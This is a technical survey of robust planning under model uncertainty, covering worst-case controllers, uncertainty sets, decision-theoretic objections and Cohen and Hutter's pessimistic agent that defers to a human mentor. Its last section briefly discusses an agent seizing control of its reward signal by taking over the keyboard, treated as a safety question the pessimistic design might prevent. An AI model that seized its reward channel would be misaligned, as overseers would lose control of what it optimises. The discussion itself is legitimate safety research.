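In a small test, an agent had to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three locations. The agent could tell whether the obstacle was in its row, but not its own position. Controllers tuned to one obstacle location hit the obstacle at least once on average when it was in at least one of the other two. The robust controller, which had two nodes, had at most a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle in any of the three locations.

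The larger tests covered six problems with between 81 and about 131,000 models. The baselines, which could not handle the full sets, trained on ten randomly chosen models. They either solved each model separately and kept the policy with the best worst case, or maximised the average return under a uniform prior. Every method had an hour to run.

On the largest problem, the best baseline achieved 64% of the robust controller's worst-case value over the full set of models. In one run on a grid with about 12,000 possible models, the worst-case return was −206 for the controller trained on all models, −220 for the same method trained on ten, and −230 for the best baseline. But on a problem with 1,600 models, training on ten models gave a worst-case value 23% higher than training on all of them. The search for the worst model was exact, so the gradient steps must have missed a better controller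 when training on all the models.

Pessimistic iterative planning also alternates between a policy and its worst model. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, apply it to partially observed problems with an interval for each transition probability. One round goes as follows:

1. Compute an approximately optimal policy for the current model and simulate it.
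2. Train a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one period to the next, to imitate that policy.
3. Group similar summaries into a few memory nodes, which turns the network into a finite-state controller.
4. Calculate a worst-case value for the controller, and use a linear program to pick an unfavourable model for the next round.

The third step is necessary because one can evaluate a network's return only by simulation, while a controller allows an exact calculation. The fourth step lets the adversary choose different probabilities for different memory nodes, so it gives a lower bound on the guarantee against a static adversary. This bound can be far too low if the controller uses its memory to identify the model. In the two-model example, the adversary could use p = 0 in node 1 and p = 1 in node 2. The controller would then always reach the bad state, and the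 calculation would give 0 instead of 4.29.

In the experiments, the agent used memory mainly to compensate for not seeing the full state. On an aircraft collision problem, controllers with up to nine nodes had a median worst-case cost of 103.3 over 20 runs. An earlier method based on convex programming reached 116.0 with three nodes and 116.6 with nine. An agent that could see the full state would have a worst-case cost of 94.2. The earlier method also did worse with more nodes on other problems, although a larger controller can represent any policy that a smaller one can. But with three nodes, it had the best result on one of the four problems, where the agent had to gather information. The policies that the network imitated were known to be poor at this.

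### A treatment policy trained against an adversary

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to decide each month whether a patient with metastatic prostate cancer should receive the drug abiraterone. Pausing treatment can help because it lets drug-sensitive cancer cells survive and compete with resistant ones. The networks receive the level of a blood marker relative to its starting value, but not the number of each kind of cell, so they have to infer the patient's condition from the history. All results come from a simulator fitted to data from 32 patients.

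The adversary could choose among 32 versions of the tumour dynamics, which differed in growth rates and in how strongly the cells competed. Each month the adversary chose the version with probability ρ, and otherwise the simulator drew one at random. The objective was thus a worst case over the dynamics but an average over patients. Training alternated between four updates of the adversary and one of the policy.

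The table shows the average number of months before the disease progressed in 1,000 simulated patients. The threshold rule, which comes from a clinical trial, pauses treatment when the marker falls below half its starting value and resumes treatment when the marker returns to its starting value.

| Policy | Original dynamics | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with ρ = 0.25 | 48.8 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 23.3 |
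| Recurrent, trained on the original dynamics | 50.4 | 45.7 | 39.1 | 17.5 |
| Threshold rule | 29.6 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 11.7 |
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

The threshold rule uses only the latest reading and whether treatment is currently on, so the table comes close to comparing policies with and without memory. However, the networks were trained, while the rule's two thresholds were fixed in advance. A comparison with a trained network without recurrence would have isolated the effect of memory.

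It is also unclear how much the adversary contributed. The robustly trained network was 7.6 months better than the other network even at ρ = 0, where there is no adversary and the dynamics vary at random. At ρ = 0.25, networks trained with ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.25 differed by less than 0.1 months. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on varied dynamics.

Xie and colleagues also ask how many simulated patients are needed for a policy to do well on new ones. Since there are infinitely many history-dependent policies, they use a covering argument, which replaces them with a finite list:

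1. If the action probabilities of two policies differ by at most ν in total after every history, their returns over T periods differ by at most T² r_max ν/2 for every patient. (Rewards lie between 0 and r_max.)
2. With A actions, at most (1+4/ν)^(A−1) distributions are enough to have one within ν of any other. Choosing one of them for each of H histories gives a list of at most (1+4/ν)^((A−1)H) policies.
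3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a policy's average over N sampled patients is far from its true average falls exponentially in N. To cover the whole list at once, N has to grow with the logarithm of its length, and so in proportion to H.
4. Every other policy is close to one on the list, so the sample average is accurate for it too. This includes the policy that does best on the sample.

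The required sample size grows exponentially with the horizon because H does. With two observations and two actions, the bound requires about 1.5 million patients for five periods and 2.1 billion for ten for the average return to be within 10% of the maximum possible total with 95% confidence.

A second theorem avoids counting histories by assuming that similar patients have similar returns under every policy considered. The error then shrinks roughly like N^(−1/4) for patients described by four numbers, as here, so halving it takes about 16 times as many patients. The article derives this assumption from the condition that transition probabilities change gradually with the patient's parameters. Its own cancer model does not meet this condition, because the next state is certain and a slight change in a parameter moves all the probability to a different state.

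Both theorems concern the average patient. They do not extend to the worst case, because a random sample can easily miss a rare patient for whom the policy fails.

### When the search misses the worst model

A guarantee is a minimum over models, so any search that misses the minimum overestimates the guarantee. For example, the policy that tosses a coin on the first trip and then learns guarantees 4.29 if p is 0 or 1, but only 2.37 if p can also lie in between. If we test only the two extremes, we will report 4.29 in both cases. Choosing the policy with the highest reported guarantee makes this worse, because it favours policies whose worst models the search has missed.

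The adversary used in training gives a particularly poor estimate of a policy's worst-case value, because the policy has adapted to it. Xie and colleagues therefore fixed each policy and trained a new adversary against it for 2,000 updates. They acknowledge that the result is still an upper estimate of the worst-case value. Repeating the search from different starting points and keeping the lowest result brings the estimate closer to the true value, but it remains an upper estimate.

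Some errors can be detected because they break a known inequality. In the treatment study, an adversary with any ρ can reproduce the random draws of ρ = 0, so a policy's exact worst case cannot improve as ρ rises. But the threshold rule scored 19.04 months at ρ = 0 and 19.13 at ρ = 0.1. The difference is small and may be partly sampling noise, but the adversary at ρ = 0.1 did not find a response as harmful as choosing at random.

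The upper bounds B(w) provide another test. When p can take any value, a prior that puts all its weight on p = 1/2 gives an upper bound of 2.37, so the reported value of 4.29 is impossible.

To certify a guarantee, we need a lower bound on the policy's worst-case return. If the set is a finite list and the policy is a finite-state controller, exact evaluation gives the true minimum. Giving the adversary extra freedom, as in pessimistic iterative planning, gives a valid lower bound that may be very low. If the set has only a few parameters, we can evaluate the policy on a grid and subtract the most that its return could change between grid points. With p in steps of 0.01, the earlier stability bound allows a change of 0.45, so the coin-tossing policy is guaranteed a return of at least 1.92. Steps of 0.001 raise this to 2.32. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of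 parameters, so this method soon becomes impractical.

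## Choosing the uncertainty set, and objections to the worst-case criterion

Even an exact worst-case value protects the agent only if the true model is in the uncertainty set or close to it. Suppose that U comes from data and contains the true model P* with probability at least 1−δ. Let π̂ be the policy that the agent chooses after seeing the same data. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

R(π̂,P*) ≥ W(π̂).

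This guarantee, given earlier for interval sets, holds for any U because, whenever P* is in U, R(π̂,P*) is one of the returns whose infimum is W(π̂). If π̂ is optimal for U, then W(π̂) = V*(U). If the agent has only a certified lower bound on W(π̂), R(π̂,P*) is at least that bound with the same probability.

Petrik and Russell (2019) point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that "with probability at least 1−δ" can mean two things. For a frequentist, the model is fixed and the data are random, so with δ = 0.05 at least 95% of the datasets the agent might have collected lead to a valid bound. For a Bayesian, the data are fixed and the model is uncertain, so the bound is valid with at least 95% posterior probability given those data.

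### Balls around the observed frequencies

The intervals in the first section limit each transition probability separately. Another common choice limits the total deviation of a whole row of the transition table. For a given state and action, let p̂ be the observed next-state frequencies after n trials. The L1 ball of radius ψ contains every distribution p with

Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ ψ.

This sum is twice the largest amount by which p̂ overstates the probability of any group of next states. For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an overstatement above ψ/2 to exp(−nψ²/2). With S states and A actions there are 2^S groups and SA rows, so the total chance of an error is at most SA × 2^S × exp(−nψ²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives the radius

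ψ = √( (2/n) ln(SA × 2^S / δ) ).

For three states, two actions, 100 trials per row and δ = 0.05, the radius ψ is 0.37. The worst row in the ball is easy to find because the adversary moves ψ/2, here 0.185, of the probability from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest. With 10 trials per row, the radius is 1.17, and the adversary can move more than half of the probability.

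A divergence ball uses relative entropy instead and contains every p with

Σ p̂(s′) ln( p̂(s′) / p(s′) ) ≤ ρ.

These are the distributions under which the observed data are not too unlikely. For large n, an approximate radius is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by 2n. With three next states, this simplifies to ln(1/δ′)/n, where δ′ is the tolerated error per row. Splitting a total error of 0.05 equally among six rows gives δ′ = 1/120 and, after 100 trials, a radius of ρ = 0.048.

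The two balls differ most in how they treat next states that have never occurred. After 100 trials, the L1 ball allows such a state a probability of up to 0.185, and the divergence ball only 0.047. The lower figure is easier to defend, since a state with probability 0.047 has only about a 1 in 120 chance of never occurring in 100 trials. But the chi-squared radius is an approximation, and Petrik and Russell object that likelihood-based sets require complex modelling and have no guarantee for finite samples.

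### How large the set should be

A larger set is more likely to contain the true model, but it lowers every guarantee and favours actions that have been tried many times. Suppose an old treatment has worked in 60% of 1,000 cases and a new one in 75% of 50 cases. The table gives the lower end of each Hoeffding interval, with the tolerated error split equally between the two treatments.

| Confidence | Worst case, old treatment | Worst case, new treatment | Robust choice |
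|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.545 | 0.505 | Old |
| 95% | 0.553 | 0.541 | Old |
| 80% | 0.561 | 0.577 | New |

At 95% confidence, the robust choice yields 0.15 less if both estimates are right. No theorem determines the correct confidence level, which depends on how bad a failed guarantee would be.

In practice, the usual sets are larger than their stated confidence requires. In simulations by Petrik and Russell with a single transition to five possible states, the lower bounds from 95% confidence regions never failed, although a 5% failure rate would have been acceptable. Solving the average model gave the tightest estimates but no useful protection.

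The excess arises because a confidence region gives a valid bound for all policies and all value functions, while the agent needs one only for the policy it will use. Let v̂ be that policy's robust value function. The bound is valid if, for each state and the action taken there, the worst-case expectation of v̂(s′) over the set is no higher than its true expectation. Following the policy for one period in the true model and collecting v̂ afterwards is then worth at least v̂. Each repetition of this step replaces more of v̂ with true rewards, so in the limit the policy's true value is at least v̂. The set can therefore give a valid bound without containing the true model.

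The set depends on v̂, which in turn depends on the set, so Petrik and Russell's algorithm starts from a guess at v̂. It draws models from the Bayesian posterior to build a small set that is safe for that guess. It then solves the robust problem, adds the resulting value function to the list for which the set must be safe, and repeats. The procedure may never stop, in which case one can use ordinary Bayesian regions instead. In the five-state test, the algorithm's bounds failed about 5% of the time, as intended. In two full decision problems, its bounds were tighter than those from confidence regions but never failed, so even these sets were larger than necessary.

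### The cost of making a set rectangular

Rectangular sets are easy to compute with, but they contain combinations of errors that are almost impossible given the data. Suppose a process starts in one of 100 states with equal probability and ends after one reward. The estimated reward probability in each state has an independent, roughly normal error with standard deviation σ. To cover all 100 true values with 95% confidence, a rectangular set must allow each to lie up to 3.48σ below its estimate. The adversary can then lower the average return by 3.48σ, although the chance that all 100 estimates are at least that much too high is about 10⁻³⁶⁰.

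An ellipsoid with the same 95% coverage limits the sum of the squared errors, so if one error is large, the others must be smaller. It allows the average to fall by only 1.12σ. A 95% interval for the average itself has a half-width of 0.20σ, because independent errors mostly cancel.

Rectangular sets can also break known links between transitions, such as the link between the two actions in the two-model example. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a compromise, r-rectangularity, that keeps some of these links. Each row is a known weighted average of a few unknown distributions, and only these distributions vary independently. For example, if a storm slows traffic on every route, one unknown distribution can be part of the rows for all the routes.

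### Ignoring how likely the models are

Once U is fixed, the worst-case criterion ignores how probable each model in it is. Suppose that in the two-model example, with γ = 0.9, the agent is 99% sure that action 1 is right. Trying action 1 first and then learning returns 4.74 if the agent is right and 3.84 if it is wrong, an average of 4.73. The robust policy still chooses its first action by a coin toss and returns 4.29 in either model. Compared with trying action 1 first, it loses 0.45 in the likely model and gains 0.45 in the unlikely one.

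The Bayesian alternative is to choose the policy with the highest average return under a single prior. A classic argument for this comes from Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 model of choice, which derives a single prior from axioms about preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, changed those axioms to allow for several priors. Their agent ranks acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of nature. In our setting, a policy is an act, and the possible models are the states of nature. The axioms are:

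1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. Preferences are continuous, so a small enough change in an act does not reverse a strict preference.
3. If one act has an outcome at least as good as another's in every state of nature, the agent likes it at least as much (monotonicity).
4. The agent prefers f to g exactly if it prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that act (certainty-independence).
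5. If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either (uncertainty aversion).
6. The agent is not indifferent between all acts (non-degeneracy).

An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set C of priors. Its preferences determine C uniquely.

The fourth axiom, certainty-independence, replaces the classical independence axiom and covers only mixtures with constant acts, instead of mixtures with any act. In the two-model example, "always action 1" returns (4.74, 0) and "always action 2" returns (0, 4.74), so a worst-case agent is indifferent between them. Classical independence would then require the agent to be indifferent between "always action 2" and an equal mixture of the two. But the agent prefers the mixture, which returns 2.37 in both models, because the two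 policies fail in different models. Mixing with a constant act provides no such hedge, so the agent still satisfies certainty-independence.

The axioms also suggest a reply to the objection about probabilities. The worst case over U corresponds to a set C that contains every prior on U, but C can be smaller, so the agent can use what it knows about probabilities without naming an exact figure. For example, if the agent will say only that action 1 is right with a probability between 0.9 and 1, the policy with the best worst-case average tries action 1 first, and its average is at least 4.65.

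A Bayesian can answer that the axioms show only that worst-case choice is coherent, not that it is wise. The axioms do not determine which priors belong in C, and an agent with several priors may later want to abandon its plan. But choosing a single prior also requires judgement. A Bayesian policy's average return is only as reliable as the prior, and a high average can include a very poor return in a model whose probability the agent has underestimated.

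### Robust policies that another policy dominates

A policy can have the best worst case even though another policy does better in some models and no worse in any. In the earlier example with models A and B, where γ = 1/2 and a wrong action delays the reward, the robust policy that plays action 1 first and action 2 from then on has the return vector (1, 2). A policy that plays action 1 twice before switching has the return vector (1, 1), because the reward of 4 in model B arrives two periods late. Both policies guarantee 1, so the worst-case criterion ranks them equally.

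*Objective and Subjective Rationality* puts the contrast in terms of priors. Choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in a set, and "subjectively rational" if f's minimum expected utility over the set is at least as high as g's. The expected utility of (1, 2) is at least as high as that of (1, 1) under every prior over A and B, and strictly higher under all but one. But both have a minimum of 1, so comparing minima ranks them equally.

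For a finite list of models, the defect is easy to repair by choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one with the highest sum of returns across the models. The notes prove that such a policy exists and that no policy dominates it. A policy that dominated it would have at least as good a worst case and a higher sum, contradicting the choice. The sum can also use other positive weights, such as a prior that gives every model positive probability.

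For infinite s-rectangular sets, *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) combines the worst-case criterion with a "best-effort" requirement that no other policy dominates the chosen one. In the paper's example, an agent tries to move from a state without reward to a state with a reward of 1. Action 1 succeeds with probability ξ and action 2 with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 1/2. If ξ = 0, neither action can succeed, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and is robust optimal. But only the policy that always plays action 2 is best-effort. If ξ = 1/2 and γ = 0.9, it returns 6.21, while always playing action 1 returns 4.50.

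Abate and colleagues first find the policies with the best worst case, then keep those with the best *best* case. If exactly one policy remains, it is best-effort. If several remain, one may still be better than another, as when two policies have returns of (1, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3) in three models, with the same minimum and maximum. The method then compares how quickly the policies' returns rise as the transition probabilities move away from the worst model and, if necessary, how quickly they fall as the probabilities move away from the best one. It covers only stationary policies.

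Ties of this kind occur in software. Abate and colleagues ran PRISM, a popular tool for analysing decision processes, on grids where every move had two versions, one that slipped with a fixed probability and a better one that slipped at most that often. When the input listed the worse version first, PRISM chose the better one in only 21% to 23% of states. Adding the second optimisation raised this to all states and less than doubled the total running time.

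Breaking ties is a mild correction, because it never lowers the guarantee. An agent that breaks ties this way still prefers returns of (1, 1) to returns of (0.99, 100). Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies whose worst case is nearly optimal, which would require someone to decide how much of the guarantee to give up.

### One hopeless model, and minimax regret

The preference for (1, 1) over (0.99, 100) also shows how one bad model can dominate the choice. If every policy does poorly in some model, small differences there outweigh large differences elsewhere. Minimax regret addresses this by comparing each return with what was achievable. The regret of π in model P is

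sup over π′ of R(π′,P) − R(π,P),

and the criterion selects the policy whose largest regret over U is lowest. Suppose the agent must choose one of two policies:

| Policy | Return in ordinary model | Return in hopeless model | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Ambitious | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The worst-case criterion selects the cautious policy because it gains 0.1 in the hopeless model, whereas minimax regret selects the ambitious policy. In the two-model example, the two criteria select the same policies, because an agent that knows the model earns 4.74 in either one, so regret is always 4.74 minus the return.

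Coverage also gives a guarantee on regret. If U contains the true model with probability at least 1−δ, then with at least that probability the policy's return falls short of the true optimum by no more than the policy's largest regret over U. This bounds what the agent loses by not knowing the model, but it does not keep the return above any fixed level, which may matter more to an agent that must avoid ruin.

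Minimax regret also has a flaw, because adding a policy can reverse the ranking of two existing ones. If two policies have return vectors (6, 2) and (3, 4), their largest regrets are 2 and 3, so the agent picks the first. If a third policy with returns (0, 7) becomes available, the largest regrets are 5, 3 and 6, and the agent switches to the second. Under the worst-case criterion, the agent picks the second policy in both situations.

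Lutz and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard for deterministic stationary policies by translating logical formulas into models. Each formula is a set of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", that must all hold. Each clause becomes a model and each variable a state, where the agent's action sets the variable to true or false. The agent visits the variables in turn and earns 1 as soon as one of them satisfies the clause. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that knows the model earns 1 in every model, so a policy with no regret exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

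When the agent can choose among several prepared policies, as in their August 2026 article, the aim is to minimise its largest regret over the models, assuming it uses the best prepared policy for each model. In the two-model example, a single deterministic stationary policy has a largest regret of 4.74, while two policies, one for each action, reduce it to zero.

Optimising regret directly can help even with a single policy. In a rescue problem with 12 possible models, the exact algorithm found a policy with a largest regret of 0.34. The policy found by solving the average model had a largest regret of 0.58, and the best of the policies tailored to single models had 0.49.

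### Pessimism without Markov states

All the models so far have been fixed transition tables over known states. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the worst-case criterion to environments in which the next observation and reward can depend on the entire history. The goal is an agent that avoids disasters its designers cannot describe in advance.

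The agent has a prior over a countable class of environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. In each period, it lists the environments from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the deterministic policy with the highest worst-case value over this list. With β = 0.95, the list is a kind of 95% credible set, and raising β makes the agent more pessimistic.

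Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action. To decide when to defer, the agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs and calculates the value the modelled mentor would achieve in that environment. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0.

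Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy both have positive prior probability and that the true rewards never fall below some positive number. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's expected future return is at least the mentor's minus an error that tends to 0. The probability of consulting the mentor also tends to 0.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. With high probability, the agent never causes E for the first time on its own. The proof compares the true environment μ with an invented one, μ_E:

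1. Let μ_E be identical to μ until E happens and give no reward afterwards. The class of environments is rich enough to contain it.
2. Until E happens, both environments predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant.
3. If the probability of μ_E is above 1−β, then μ_E must be on the agent's list, because the environments left off it have a total probability below 1−β.
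4. Any plan that causes E immediately then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent either finds a better plan or defers to the mentor.
5. The probability that an agent assigns to the true environment rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its starting value or lower is at most 1/c.

Together, these steps show that the agent respects the precedent forever with probability at least

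1 − (1−β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. If this is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1−β to be less than 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter note that a period of learning from the mentor can raise the probability of μ. But μ_E fits the same data equally well, so if it starts out a million times less probable than μ, it stays so, and β must still be extremely close to 1.

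The theorem applies to good events as well as disasters, so a very pessimistic agent may also avoid useful new events. The mentor can still cause E, and the agent need not imitate the mentor exactly. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss whether pessimism would stop an agent from seizing control of its reward signal. The agent may be unsure whether the reward is the number that someone types into a computer or the satisfaction of the people it works for. Taking over the keyboard has a low value under the second hypothesis, so a pessimistic agent that considers both would avoid it. Their argument is informal, and they do not regard the matter as settled.

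The agent is an idealisation, since its calculations are intractable unless the class of environments is very simple. The performance results hold only in the limit. No algorithm can have a regret bound in general environments, because a single early action may lead into a trap. The agent also solves a new worst-case problem in every period, so, unlike the infra-Bayesian agents described above, it can abandon its earlier plans.
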